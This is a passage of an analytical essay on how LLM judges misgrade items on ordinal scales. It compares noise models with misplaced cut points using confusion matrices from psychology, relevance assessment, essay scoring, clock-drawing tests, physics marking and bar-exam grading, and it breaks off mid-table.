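Psychologists have studied a similar pattern in people since at least the 1950s. In an *absolute identification* experiment, a participant is given one stimulus at a time, such as a tone from a set of ten, and has to identify its number in the set. Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005) review the results in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*. People do surprisingly badly, even when they can tell any two neighbouring tones apart in a direct comparison. They do best on the lowest and highest stimuli, so a plot of accuracy against position sags in the middle, which psychologists call the *bow effect*. It occurs with loudness, pitch, length and musical tempo.

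One explanation for the bow is the Thurstonian noise model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. In this model, people perceive a noisy magnitude and compare it with internal boundaries, and they have fewer ways to go wrong at the edges of the range. Stewart and colleagues cite work from 1977 in which correcting for this asymmetry greatly reduced the bow, and they conclude that the asymmetry is a major cause.

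One way to test the idea is to remove the ends. Costall, Platt and Macrae (1981), in *Memory strategies in absolute identification of "circular" pitch*, used synthesised tones that form a circle, in which each tone sounds higher than the one before and the first also sounds higher than the last, so every tone has two neighbours. Thirteen students learned to label six such tones from 1 to 6. The advantage at the ends disappeared, even though the labels still had ends. Calculated from the published confusion matrix, accuracy was 60% for tones 1 and 6 and 62% for the four others. When students got tone 1 wrong, they called it 6 about as often as 2 (104 times against 94).

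This result fits the noise model well, but it also fits another explanation. Costall and colleagues point out that the end stimuli of an ordinary range might be perceptually distinctive, and a circle would remove that advantage too. The result does count against Eriksen and Hake's 1957 proposal that people adopt the ends of the range as remembered standards and judge everything else against them, because that theory implied that the first and last labels would serve as standards even on a circle. Costall and colleagues still allow that memory for the ends could explain part of the bow for ordinary stimuli.

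The simplest noise model also makes some wrong predictions. It predicts fewer errors when the stimuli are spread further apart, because *w* grows while *s* stays the same. But Stewart and colleagues describe an experiment in which tones covered either 420 to 563 Hz or 363 to 652 Hz, and the two confusion matrices were nearly the same. The model also predicts equal recall for middle categories of equal width, whereas people's accuracy declines gradually towards the centre. The bow appears even in measures of how well people tell neighbouring stimuli apart, where having only one neighbour should give no advantage.

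Most of the rival explanations add something that makes judgments less precise in the middle:

- People may count steps from a remembered anchor at either end, so that their errors accumulate on the way to the middle.
- Attention may linger at the edges of the range, which makes perception there more precise.
- People may have a limited capacity for turning a perceived magnitude into a response, so a larger set of labels leads to more confusion.
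- People may compare each stimulus with remembered examples, of which those at the ends have fewer similar neighbours.

*Autocorrelation in category judgement* (2023) also attributes the bow to a larger variance of responses in the middle of the range. In *Absolute Memory for Tempo in Musicians and Non-Musicians*, participants were worst at identifying the central tempo of the set, 101 beats per minute, but best at producing it. This suggests that the difficulty may lie in choosing a label.

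Stewart and colleagues favour a different account, in which people judge each stimulus against the previous one and have no lasting memory of absolute magnitudes. This account remains disputed. Other psychologists objected that it failed to predict higher accuracy after large jumps between stimuli. Stewart (2007) replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that it does predict this when fitted to the raw data, though it underestimates the effect.

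It is uncertain how much of this carries over to LLM judges. The relative account can't explain the errors of a judge that grades every item in a fresh conversation, because it has no previous item to compare with. The end categories' advantage of having only one neighbour does carry over, since it applies to any noisy estimate on a scale with ends. Extra noise in the middle could affect LLM judges too, but that would need evidence from each task.

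### A test on German texts

Ahlers, Brunsmann and Schilling (2025), in *Classifying German Language Proficiency Levels Using Large Language Models*, provide enough detail to test the model. They used the six levels of a European framework for language skills, from A1 for beginners through A2, B1, B2 and C1 to C2 for the most proficient. For some of the essays, the reference label is literally a set of cut points on a test score: 60 to 79 for B2, 80 to 89 for C1 and 90 to 100 for C2. (The score measures the author's German, not the essay's.)

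The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on 154 texts per level and tested it on 25 others per level. It classified 77% correctly, and all 35 errors were off by one level. An *F1 score* combines recall with *precision*, the share of texts assigned to a level that belong there. A1 and C2 had the highest F1 scores, at 0.857 and 0.837, while the middle levels scored between 0.681 and 0.778.

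Recall is only slightly higher at the ends of the scale (78%) than in the middle (76%), so this pattern supports the noise model less than it first appears to. C2's F1 score is high because of its precision. The model was right all 18 times it gave that label, but it missed 7 of the 25 texts at that level.

Two other versions of the judge make the comparison more informative. One was the same model without fine-tuning, with an example text for each level in its prompt. The other was a *probing classifier*, a small separate network that the researchers trained to read the level from Llama's internal activations. If all six levels are equally wide, the noise model has one free number, *s*/*w*. The total count of errors determines that number, so the noise model's other figures are predictions.

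| Version | End recall: observed (predicted) | Middle recall: observed (predicted) | Distant errors: observed (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 74% (76%) | 52% (51%) | 9 (4) |
| Probing classifier | 75% (80%) | 61% (59%) | 1 (1) |
| Fine-tuned model | 78% (86%) | 76% (72%) | 0 (0) |

The probing classifier's results fit this explanation well. Its recalls for the middle levels were 75%, 55%, 60% and 55%, which is about the scatter expected with 20 texts per level.

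The prompted model matches the noise model even better on average, but not at individual levels. It recognised 84% of B2 texts and 24% of C1 texts, while the noise model predicts about 51% for both, give or take ten points. Category width might explain some of the difference, since C1 covers half as many points on the test score as B2. But the fine-tuned model had the opposite pattern, recognising 64% of B2 texts and 84% of C1 texts. So width can't be the full explanation, and the agreement in the averages is partly luck.

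For the fine-tuned model, 11 of the 35 errors fell on the two end levels, compared with the 7 expected from noise alone. Chance would produce an excess that large in about one test in twenty, so this is weak evidence that noise isn't the only cause. The direction of the errors is more informative. If noise were the only cause, about as many texts should cross a cut point upwards as downwards, given equal numbers of texts on both sides.

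| Cut point | Graded too high across it | Graded too low across it |
|---|---|---|
| A1/A2 | 4 | 3 |
| A2/B1 | 4 | 2 |
| B1/B2 | 2 | 4 |
| B2/C1 | 5 | 4 |
| C1/C2 | 0 | 7 |

At four of the five cut points, errors in the two directions roughly balance. At the last, all seven errors go the same way, as if the model's threshold for a C2 were slightly too high. Noise alone would produce a split that lopsided at a given cut point one time in 64, but the chance of seeing one at any of the five is higher.

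The choice of texts makes it harder to conclude that the end categories are easy to grade. Because there were so few genuine beginners' texts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 122 of the 179 texts at A1. At C2, 58 of the 196 texts were academic summaries by native speakers. A classifier might recognise the style of a language model or a native speaker without assessing proficiency. The native speakers' texts are also probably far above the last cut point, which alone would raise recall at C2.

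Other work on the same six levels gives mixed support. In *CEFR-Annotated WordNet* (2025), which classifies the difficulty of words in context, some models had high recall at A1, A2 and C2, and with enough varied training data most of their errors were off by one level. A2 is a middle level, so the ends were not uniquely easy. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French essays, found that a model relied heavily on vocabulary errors. It tended to misjudge C2 texts with more of these errors. It also graded some B1 texts as A1, two levels too low, for their poor vocabulary, although human graders had valued their fluency and syntax. Having only one neighbour protects an end category from random noise, but helps little when a judge relies too heavily on one feature.

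### Where noise stops being enough

The noise model can account for moderate gaps, like those of the probing classifier, but not for a judge that does worse at the ends than in the middle. When Ahlers and colleagues gave Llama a plain English prompt without examples, it never used C1 or C2, and it labelled 21 of 25 A1 texts and all 25 A2 texts as B1. Recall was 6% at the ends and 32% in the middle, whereas unbiased noise on equally wide categories always gives higher recall at the ends.

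Modest noise also can't produce a recall near 8%, like ProofAutoGrader's on Almost proofs. With equal widths, recall in the middle falls that low only if the noise is about five times the width of a category. Recall at the ends would then be 54%, but ProofAutoGrader recognised 92% of the Correct proofs. Unequal widths explain a little more of the low recall on Almost. If each category's width is proportional to the number of proofs in it, the noise that gives 92% recall on Correct gives about 69% on Almost.

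ProofAutoGrader graded 98 Almost proofs too high and 51 too low, an imbalance that the noise model does not explain. The model can account for the low recall if most Correct proofs lie far above the last cut point, where even heavy noise rarely changes the grade, and Almost is only a fifth as wide as the noise. But under those assumptions, Almost proofs should be graded too low about as often as too high. A judge whose cut points differ from the rubric's could produce both the low recall and the lopsided errors with hardly any noise.

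## Where the judge puts its own cut points

Suppose that a judge estimates quality without any noise but divides the scale in the wrong places. It then misgrades exactly those items that lie between one of its own cut points and the rubric's. Four simple versions of this judge leave four different confusion matrices:

- A *lenient* judge has all its cut points too low.
- A *severe* judge has them all too high.
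- A *collapsing* judge squeezes the middle categories into narrow bands and gives their other items an end label.
- A *crowding* judge leaves only narrow bands for the end labels, so it pushes items into the middle.

In the table below, the categories again have width 1, so the rubric's cut points are at 1, 2 and 3. Each category holds 100 evenly spread items. Each cell shows how many items the judge labeled incorrect, partial, almost correct and correct, in that order.

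| Reference label | Lenient (cuts at 0.6, 1.6, 2.6) | Severe (1.4, 2.4, 3.4) | Collapsing (1.6, 2, 2.4) | Crowding (0.4, 2, 3.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 60, 40, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 40, 60, 0, 0 |
| Partial | 0, 60, 40, 0 | 40, 60, 0, 0 | 60, 40, 0, 0 | 0, 100, 0, 0 |
| Almost correct | 0, 0, 60, 40 | 0, 40, 60, 0 | 0, 0, 40, 60 | 0, 0, 100, 0 |
| Correct | 0, 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 40, 60 | 0, 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 60, 40 |

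Only the collapsing judge is strong at both ends of the scale and weak in the middle. The lenient and severe judges each have perfect recall at one end but do no better at the other end than in the middle. The crowding judge is weaker at the ends than in the middle. Its matrix is identical to that of the inward judge from the first section, which graded by tone. A matrix alone therefore can't show whether a judge has misplaced a cut point or is responding to the wrong feature.

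Every error in the table is off by one category, because no cut point has moved by a whole category. The judge misgrades every item that falls between the rubric's cut point and its own, so the errors lie near the rubric's cut points but only on one side of each. Running the judge again would reproduce the same errors.

The direction of the errors distinguishes misplaced cut points from noise, which moves items across a cut point in both directions. A judge that collapses the middle categories into the end ones moves items down across the lowest cut point and up across the highest. ProofAutoGrader's errors on IMO-GradingBench fit this pattern. It graded many more Partial proofs as Incorrect than Incorrect proofs as Partial, and many more Almost proofs as Correct than Correct proofs as Almost.

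### How expectations squeeze out a middle label

A judge can fail to use a middle label even if it reads the evidence well, because it gives that label a low prior probability. Suppose that 45% of proofs are Correct and 5% are Almost, and that the judge finds a gap in 70% of Almost proofs and, wrongly, in 10% of Correct ones. The judge then finds gaps in Correct proofs that make up 4.5% of the total and in Almost proofs that make up 3.5%. Even when it finds a gap, Correct is the more likely of the two labels.

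- Correct, with a gap found: 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.045
- Almost, with a gap found: 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035

When the judge finds a gap, Correct is still more likely than Almost, even though gaps are seven times as common in Almost proofs. When it finds no gap, Correct is much more likely. A judge that always picks the more likely label will therefore call all of these proofs Correct. This minimizes total errors, but recall on Almost is zero. The judge would use the Almost label only if more than about 6.4% of proofs were Almost.

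On a continuous scale, the same reasoning moves a cut point. Suppose that the evidence for each proof scatters around the centre of its category with standard deviation *s*, and that the centres of two neighbouring categories are a distance *d* apart. The cut with the fewest errors then lies away from the midpoint, towards the rarer category, by

(*s*²/*d*) × ln(prevalence of the commoner category / prevalence of the rarer one).

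With *d* = 1 and the nine-to-one ratio above, the shift is 0.35 for *s* = 0.4 and 1.41 for *s* = 0.8. If we count only confusions with Correct, recall on Almost would drop from 89% to 64% in the first case and from 73% to 13% in the second. So the expectation lowers recall moderately when the evidence is fairly clear, and leaves the label almost unused when the evidence is poor. This is one way noise and misplaced cuts can make each other worse.

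The calculation can't be applied directly to IMO-GradingBench, where middling proofs were common. With 30% Correct and 16% Almost, the same signal would favour Almost over Correct by 0.112 to 0.030. Only a prior the judge already had, perhaps from training text in which nearly complete proofs are rare, could keep it from using Almost there. The confusion matrix is consistent with this conjecture but doesn't show where the cut points came from.

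*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* includes a test of several judges, one of which reports its probabilities. The judges rated single turns of a dialogue as "No", "Somewhat" or "Yes" on criteria such as whether the turn was interesting. The reference label was "Somewhat" in 32.6% of cases. Luna chose it in 24.6%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 13.5%, Jev in 11.2% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 10.3%.

Jev's average probability for "Somewhat" was 17%, so picking the likeliest label did shrink the category, from 17% to 11%. But most of the shortfall was already in the probabilities. (Part of it also comes from the reference labels, which are rounded averages. One "Yes" and one "No" average to "Somewhat", and individual raters chose that answer only 26.5% of the time.)

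### Search relevance: severe, then lenient

Search evaluation has the longest record of LLM judges on a graded scale. TREC, a series of tests organised by the US standards agency NIST, employs people to grade passages on the 0-to-3 relevance scale from the first section. Developers then use the grades to compare search systems.

In an early trial, Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues had GPT-3.5 regrade all 10,828 passages from one year's test, with a few graded examples in the prompt (*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, 2023). Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues released UMBRELA, a grading tool that reproduces a method from Microsoft's search engine Bing, and ran it with GPT-4o, without examples, on five years of TREC passages (*UMBRELA*, 2024). The table shows the share of passages at each human grade that the judge graded the same.

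| Human grade | GPT-3.5 (2023) | UMBRELA with GPT-4o (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | about 75% |
| 1 | 26% | about 50% |
| 2 | 25% | about 30% |
| 3 | 23% | about 45% |

GPT-3.5 graded well only at the bottom of the scale. It graded 3,814 passages too low and 1,952 too high, even though 40% of the passages had a human grade of 0 and so couldn't be graded too low. It gave 86% of the best passages at least a 1 but seldom gave them a 3. This is mostly the pattern of a severe judge. However, about 30% of its errors were far from the human grade, which a modest shift in the cut points wouldn't produce.

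In a simpler test, Faggioli and colleagues asked two models only whether a passage was relevant, using 100 passages of each grade. GPT-3.5 labelled 65 of the grade-2 passages and 16 of the grade-0 passages relevant. For YouChat, an assistant built into a search engine, the counts were 93 and 42. Under the noise model, these figures imply that the two were similarly good at telling the grades apart (the centres of the two grades lie 1.4 standard deviations apart for GPT-3.5 and 1.7 for YouChat). The main difference is that YouChat's cut point was much lower.

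UMBRELA did better on the upper grades, but it agreed with human assessors less often on the top grade than on grade 1, a middle grade. In the 2019 data, it gave a 0 to many passages that human assessors had graded 3. Upadhyay and colleagues checked some of these by hand and agreed with the model. For example, the human assessor had given a 3 to a passage about the Thai flag when the question was about the daily life of Thai people.

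The prompt may also have moved the judge's cut points. It repeated the assessors' definitions of the grades but added an instruction to give a 3 only if the passage "only and entirely refers to the topic". On the human scale, a 3 required a passage dedicated to the query that contains the exact answer. A passage can meet either condition without meeting the other.

Despite these errors, UMBRELA's grades ranked search systems in much the same order as the human grades did. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.87 and 0.94 over the five years. This means the two sets of grades put only 3% to 6% of system pairs in opposite orders. A system's score is an average over dozens of queries, and a misplaced cut point tends to raise or lower every system's score together, so many grades can be wrong without changing the order.

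UMBRELA graded leniently when it was used on passages for a new TREC test later in 2024. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared its grades with those of NIST's assessors on 27 queries. This time the judge did not have the added instruction, and it had the same definitions as the assessors. The table gives the average number of passages per query at each grade.

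| Grader | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST assessors | 172 | 73 | 57 | 27 |
| UMBRELA | 108 | 115 | 77 | 33 |

The assessors gave 157 passages per query at least a 1, and UMBRELA gave 225. The lowest cut seems to have moved most. The totals for grade 3 look close (27 against 33 per query), but the graders often disagreed about which passages deserved it. Both gave a 3 to only 263 passages in all, or about 10 per query, and UMBRELA also gave a 3 to 384 passages that the assessors had marked as 2.

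Some of UMBRELA's leniency came from inferences that the assessors would not make. One query asked what change Marius made in the Roman empire. A passage of quiz clues described a low-born Roman who rose to command the army, but didn't name him. UMBRELA gave the passage a 3 and the assessor gave it a 0, and neither grade is clearly wrong.

Tau was again high, at 0.89 for a score based on the top 20 results, but it averaged only 0.55 when the researchers calculated it separately for each query.

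### Overrating in 2026

GPT-4o is now an old model, and a high tau is only weak evidence of good labels. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the labels themselves in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*. They ran four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on the TREC passages from 2019 and 2020, using variations of the UMBRELA prompt.

All four judges were lenient, grading between 45% and 67% of passages too high on the four-grade scale and between 5% and 12% too low. Most of the inflated grades went to irrelevant passages, which often got a 1 or a 2 but rarely a 3. So the lowest category, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had matched best, was now a main source of errors.

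When the models wrongly accepted a passage as relevant, their average probability for the chosen grade was between 87% and 99%, almost the same as when they were right. Random noise near a cut point should split the probability between two labels, so these errors look more like the result of a misplaced cut point. This is weak evidence, though, because these models give high probabilities to nearly every grade they choose.

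A second experiment, which used comparisons and so needed no cut points, suggests a problem that no choice of cuts would solve. The researchers asked each model which of two passages was more relevant to a query, then repeated the question with the passages in the opposite order. They counted contradictory verdicts as a tie. Even when one passage had the best grade available for the query and the other was unacceptable, nearly a third of cases ended in a tie. The models often failed to distinguish one end of the scale from the other, or at least let the order of the passages outweigh the difference.

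(When the two verdicts did agree, they favoured the better passage 85% to 93% of the time, counting all kinds of pairs. Outright reversals were uncommon.)

Part of the explanation is that the models responded to shared words. Yu and colleagues took passages that both people and models had graded irrelevant and added the query to the start. Gemma-3-4B then gave most of them a 3, while Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B were largely unaffected. When the researchers instead added a sentence that answered the query without using its words, most of the models gave only a 1 or a 2. Like the vocabulary judge in the first section, a judge that responds this way is partly measuring a different quality, so its cut points can't line up with the rubric's.

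The models are small, and stronger judges may be much harder to fool, but the results show that leniency in this task persisted after GPT-4o.

### Severe judges and the top of the scale

The clearest examples of severe judges come from a test on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by school students learning English. Trained raters had scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports how several judges scored 258 of the essays. Jev matched the reference label only 13.4% of the time, and 99.5% of its errors were too low. For the three LLM judges, 96.9% to 99.5% of errors were too low. The reference labels put 36.3% of the scores at levels 4 and 5, but none of these judges put more than 4.2% there.

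Yet Jev ordered the essays about as well as a human rater. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the two raters' average, and the raters' scores had the same correlation with each other. This comparison slightly favours Jev, because an average is less noisy than a single rating. Adding one level to every Jev score raised its accuracy from 13.4% to 50.4%. The two raters gave the same score 51.4% of the time.

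Almost all of Jev's shortfall in accuracy therefore comes from where it placed the scale. But its errors are not quite a uniform shift, because it also compressed the range of its scores. Its average score was 1.0 level too low for roughly the weakest third of the essays and 1.6 levels too low for the strongest group. About 41% of its errors were of two levels or more.

A small part of the gap between Jev's grades and the labels comes from rounding. Nearly half of the labels were averages that fell exactly between two levels, and the researchers rounded these up. Compared with the unrounded averages, Jev's grades were still a full level too low.

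The LLM judges and Jev may have compared the essays with fluent writing in general, which would explain why several of them were severe on the same essays. The raters had learned to score students in grades 8 to 12 who were still learning English, whereas the judges' instructions described level 5 as "native-like facility" and gave no example essays. The pattern of accuracy fits this explanation. Accuracy was worst on grammar, where level 3 is just "some errors", and best on cohesion, where the descriptions name things to look for. But Perplexity's Decider, a model of the same kind as Jev, scored 47.1% with the same instructions, so these instructions don't always make a judge severe. The paper doesn't explain the Decider's result.

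People can move their cut points too. In the same paper, judges rated how engaging chatbot replies were in two collections, PersonaChat and Topical-Chat, using identical instructions. Human raters gave the top level in 59% of their ratings for PersonaChat and 35% for Topical-Chat. The judges' scores were 0.7 to 1.0 levels too low on PersonaChat and at most 0.3 too low on Topical-Chat. Adding one level to their scores raised every judge's accuracy from at most 27% to at least 69% on PersonaChat but lowered it on Topical-Chat. One explanation is that the raters judged each reply against others in its collection while the judges kept a more constant standard, so the judges looked severe on PersonaChat because the human cut point had moved.

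Errors at the top also appear when models grade the difficulty of words. In *CEFR-Annotated WordNet*, GPT-5 labeled words in sentences with the level, from A1 to C2, at which language learners typically know that meaning of the word. For example, "bank" is A1 when it refers to money and B2 when it refers to a river. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
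| GPT-5, no examples | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5, 18 examples | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.68 |

Without examples, the two highest levels were the weakest, and the highest of all did worst. Rarity doesn't explain it, because A1 words are rarer in the source data than C1 or C2 words. With three examples per level, the score at C2 almost doubled, while the scores up to B2 hardly changed. That would make sense if GPT-5 had a poor idea of where the top levels begin. Fine-tuning a smaller model on thousands of labelled words raised C2 to 0.68 but left C1 at 0.43. In other words, C2 gained the usual advantage of an end category only after the model had learned where the category starts. (F1 scores don't give the direction of errors, so they can't confirm that GPT-5 rated hard words too easy.)

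### Judges that avoid both ends

The best example of crowding is in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, where LLMs scored clock drawings from a screening test for cognitive impairment. The LLMs had explicit descriptions of all six scores but still avoided the two extremes, 0 and 5. Vision models trained on the same kind of drawings matched the true distribution closely, so a rater can score these drawings without avoiding the extremes.

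The researchers tried to fix this by giving GPT-5 five example drawings for each score, 30 in all, and by removing the clinical terms from the prompt in case they made the model cautious. Neither got rid of the crowding. By contrast, examples did help with the word levels, most of all at the top.

Counting a score as correct when it falls within one point of the human score hides the problem. By that measure, GPT-5 was correct on 92% of drawings and the best vision model on 91%, but GPT-5's average error was larger (0.67 points against 0.52).

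Crowding explains only part of the misgrading for most of the models. The test treats a score of 3 or less as a sign of possible impairment. Of the drawings that humans scored 4 or 5, GPT-5 gave 81% a score above 3, but GPT-5.4 did so for only 45%, Claude 4 Sonnet for 31% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 28%. Crowding alone would turn a 5 into a 4, which is still above 3. The last three models also set the cut between 3 and 4 too high, which makes them severe in the upper half of the scale and lenient at the very bottom.

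Crowding could come from the way a judge turns uncertainty into one score. A judge might give a drawing a 50% chance of being a 5, a 30% chance of being a 4 and a 20% chance of being a 3. The most likely score is 5, but the average is 4.3, which rounds to 4. Because the scale runs from 0 to 5, uncertainty can only pull the average down from 5 or up from 0. A judge that reports its average therefore tends to underuse the end labels. If it reports the most likely label instead, it tends to underuse rare middle labels.

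Jev allows a partial test because its two versions work in these two ways. On the dialogue turns, the version that picks the likeliest label chose "Somewhat" for 11% of cases, and the version that rounds the average chose it for 29%. This difference is only weak support for the idea, because the two versions also produce different probabilities. When the researchers applied the averaging rule to the first version's probabilities, its accuracy barely changed (55.4% against 56.2%) and stayed well below the second version's 66.7%. Most of the difference in accuracy therefore came from the probabilities. The clock study doesn't test the idea.

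### How the scale's format moves scores

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's cut points depend only on the rubric's descriptions or also on the numbers attached to them. They reversed the numbers, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", kept the criteria unchanged, and converted the scores back afterwards. They also ran the normal rubric twice, because judges don't always repeat their own scores.

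| Judge and task | Same score when repeated | Same score when reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, summaries (1–5) | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, summaries (1–5) | 90.1% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.4, summaries (1–5) | 86.2% | 81.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B, chat replies (1–10) | 95.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.4, chat replies (1–10) | 74.4% | 58.9% |

Reversal lowered agreement by more than repetition did in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five sets of tasks. In 30 of them, the difference exceeded the two percentage points that the researchers allow for chance. Gemma repeats its scores almost perfectly, so its large drop can't be noise, and the numbers themselves must influence its scores. Kim and colleagues also cite work that estimates models' preferences for particular numbers by asking them for random ones. Such preferences would be one form of the expectations discussed above, since a judge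 could favour certain labels before reading anything.

Models can give different ratings when a scale uses letters instead of numbers. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey describes tests at the Collective Intelligence Project in which models rated how sexist a text was. The same item averaged 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 3.17 on a scale from A to E, where A meant high sexism. Padolsey suggests that models associate high numbers with good quality, as in five-star reviews, and so are less likely to give a high number for a bad trait. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because Padolsey doesn't explain how the letters were converted to numbers, and because the two scales ran in opposite directions.

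The range of the numbers also matters. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six LLMs score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Everyone could use fractions, so a longer scale didn't allow finer distinctions. The researchers compared the students' and the LLMs' average scores using an intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one group scores consistently higher. It was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

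These differences are modest, and the ranking of the scales changes with the task. Agreement was highest on 0–10 for chat replies and on 0–100 for sentence similarity. The models were fairly consistent across the three scales when they rated similarity or toxicity, but much less so for summaries and chat replies. On chat replies, Mistral-7B's agreement with itself across scales was only 0.479.

At least some of the dip on the 0–10 scale seems to come from the students whose scores served as the reference. The models agreed with one another slightly better on 0–10 than on the other two scales. The six men among the students agreed with one another less on 0–10 (0.836, against about 0.90 on the other scales), while the six women were equally consistent on 0–5 and 0–10. The models' agreement with the men also fell much further than their agreement with the women. With so few raters, this may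 be chance.

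## Middle categories that people also find unclear

The students' scores show that reference labels contain errors too. Assuming the judge is wrong whenever its grade differs from the reference label is riskiest in the middle categories, where the grade depends on how much each flaw matters and experts don't always agree on that.

### Finding flaws and weighing them

As with the proofs, a grader can often choose an end label just by looking for flaws. For a middle label, it also has to decide how much credit to deduct for each flaw and whether the flaw invalidates the work that follows.

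To illustrate how much harder this makes grading the middle categories, suppose a judge finds any given flaw 90% of the time and gives a flaw it finds the right weight 80% of the time, independently for each flaw.

- With one minor flaw, the judge gets the grade right 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8).
- With two minor flaws, it has to handle both correctly, so it gets the grade right 52% of the time.
- With five separate fatal flaws, it only has to find one and recognise it as fatal, so it gets the grade right 99.8% of the time.

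On a flawless answer, the judge only has to avoid flagging errors that aren't there. So a judge that is equally skilled across the whole scale can still do much worse in the middle, even if its cut points are in the right places.

Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, tested this contrast with handwritten answers to university physics questions. Some answers were perfect, and others contained common student misconceptions that the researchers had planted. Five models marked them against a mark scheme. On the perfect answers, the four models that could read images directly gave almost exactly the human marks. On the flawed ones, every model's average error was much larger. (The fifth model, DeepSeek-V3.2, depended on a separate tool to convert the handwriting to text, and it made errors on the perfect answers too.)

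If the four models could read the handwriting in the perfect answers, misreading probably doesn't explain their errors on the flawed ones. But near-zero error on perfect answers is limited evidence of good judgment, because a judge that gives every answer full marks would achieve it too.

An earlier part of the same study shows this concern is real. In it, the models marked typed answers that GPT-4o had written to 18 questions, and the researchers fitted a straight line to predict each model's mark from the human mark. The table gives the predictions at three points on the line.

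| Judge | Human mark 0% | Human mark 50% | Human mark 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 90% | 102% |
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 65% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 55% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 10% | 55% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2% | 50% | 98% |

GPT-4o would give about 79% to an answer that a human considered worthless. It also had the smallest error of all on the perfect handwritten answers and the largest gap between perfect and flawed ones, which is what one would expect of a very generous marker. Gemini 3.0 Pro used nearly the whole scale, so its accuracy on perfect work means more. (GPT-4o marked three answers in each prompt and the newer models marked one at a time, so the procedure may account for part of the difference.)

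Gemini 2.5 Flash and the human marker found the same flaw in one answer but weighed it differently. The student had used 0.16 m for the distance between two plates, when the question gave 0.15 m. Gemini treated this as a small numerical slip, gave credit for the later steps that followed from it, and awarded 4 out of 5. The human marker decided that the wrong value invalidated both the field strength and the acceleration calculated from it, and awarded 1. Teachers often give credit for work that follows correctly from an earlier slip, so it's far from obvious that the model was wrong, and Donaldson and colleagues acknowledge that other human markers might have used different criteria.

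Much of the difficulty goes away when it is clear how much a flaw should count. In a question on special relativity, a student left out a required change of reference frame and wrote nothing in its place. Every model gave the answer 7 out of 13, with the same marks for each part. A quantum mechanics answer fell between these two cases. Its derivation was right but its definitions were slightly imprecise, and GPT-4o gave it 17 out of 17, while the human marker gave it 15.

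The models that solved more text-based physics questions tended to make smaller errors when grading the flawed answers (a correlation of −0.68). This is only suggestive with so few models, but it fits Mahdavi and colleagues' idea that a judge needs to know where an argument leads to judge how far it got.

### How often experts agree

If a mark scheme doesn't settle how many marks to deduct for a flaw, two competent markers can find all the same flaws and still give different marks. Ospanov and colleagues had two experts mark the 48 olympiad proofs with planted errors, and the results give some idea of how often this happens. On the scale of 0 to 7, the experts gave the same mark to 28 proofs (58%). Their marks were one point apart on 13 proofs, two points apart on 4 and further apart on 3. Neither expert was noticeably harsher overall.

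These figures limit how well any judge can appear to do. Suppose that each proof has a right mark, that both experts give it equally often and independently, and that their wrong marks rarely coincide. Each expert must then be right about 76% of the time, because 0.76 × 0.76 is about 0.58, their rate of agreement. A judge that always gave the right mark would match either expert on only about three proofs in four, and the expert's errors on the rest would be counted as the judge's.

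Ospanov and colleagues had pairs of experts mark a second sample of 50 proofs, in which a language model had planted the errors. The experts gave the same mark to 51% of these proofs and never differed by more than one point. They also cite agreement of about 90% in competitions where markers only decide whether a solution is right or wrong. Some of the difference between 90% and 58% is unavoidable, because markers have more ways to disagree when they choose from eight marks than from two.

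Experts may agree less about ordinary proofs than about these, because the researchers designed the errors here to match particular deductions in the marking scheme, whereas students and models make mistakes that no scheme covers.

### One omission, two readings

A gap in the marking rules can make experts' marks differ by much more than a point. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared three trained examiners with 26 LLM judges on 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. The examiners and LLM judges all used the same question, official marking regulation, model answer and candidate's answer, and gave a mark from 0 to 10.

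The regulation grades answers on whether the conclusion is right and how good the reasoning is. An answer with the right conclusion earns 0 or 1 if its reasoning is unusable, 5 or 6 if it's acceptable, and 7 or 8 if it's good. Three answers to a question on company law reached the right conclusion but never cited Section 1023/1, the good-faith exception that decides the case. The regulation has no rule for that omission. The table shows how the examiners and five of the judges marked these answers.

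| Grader | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
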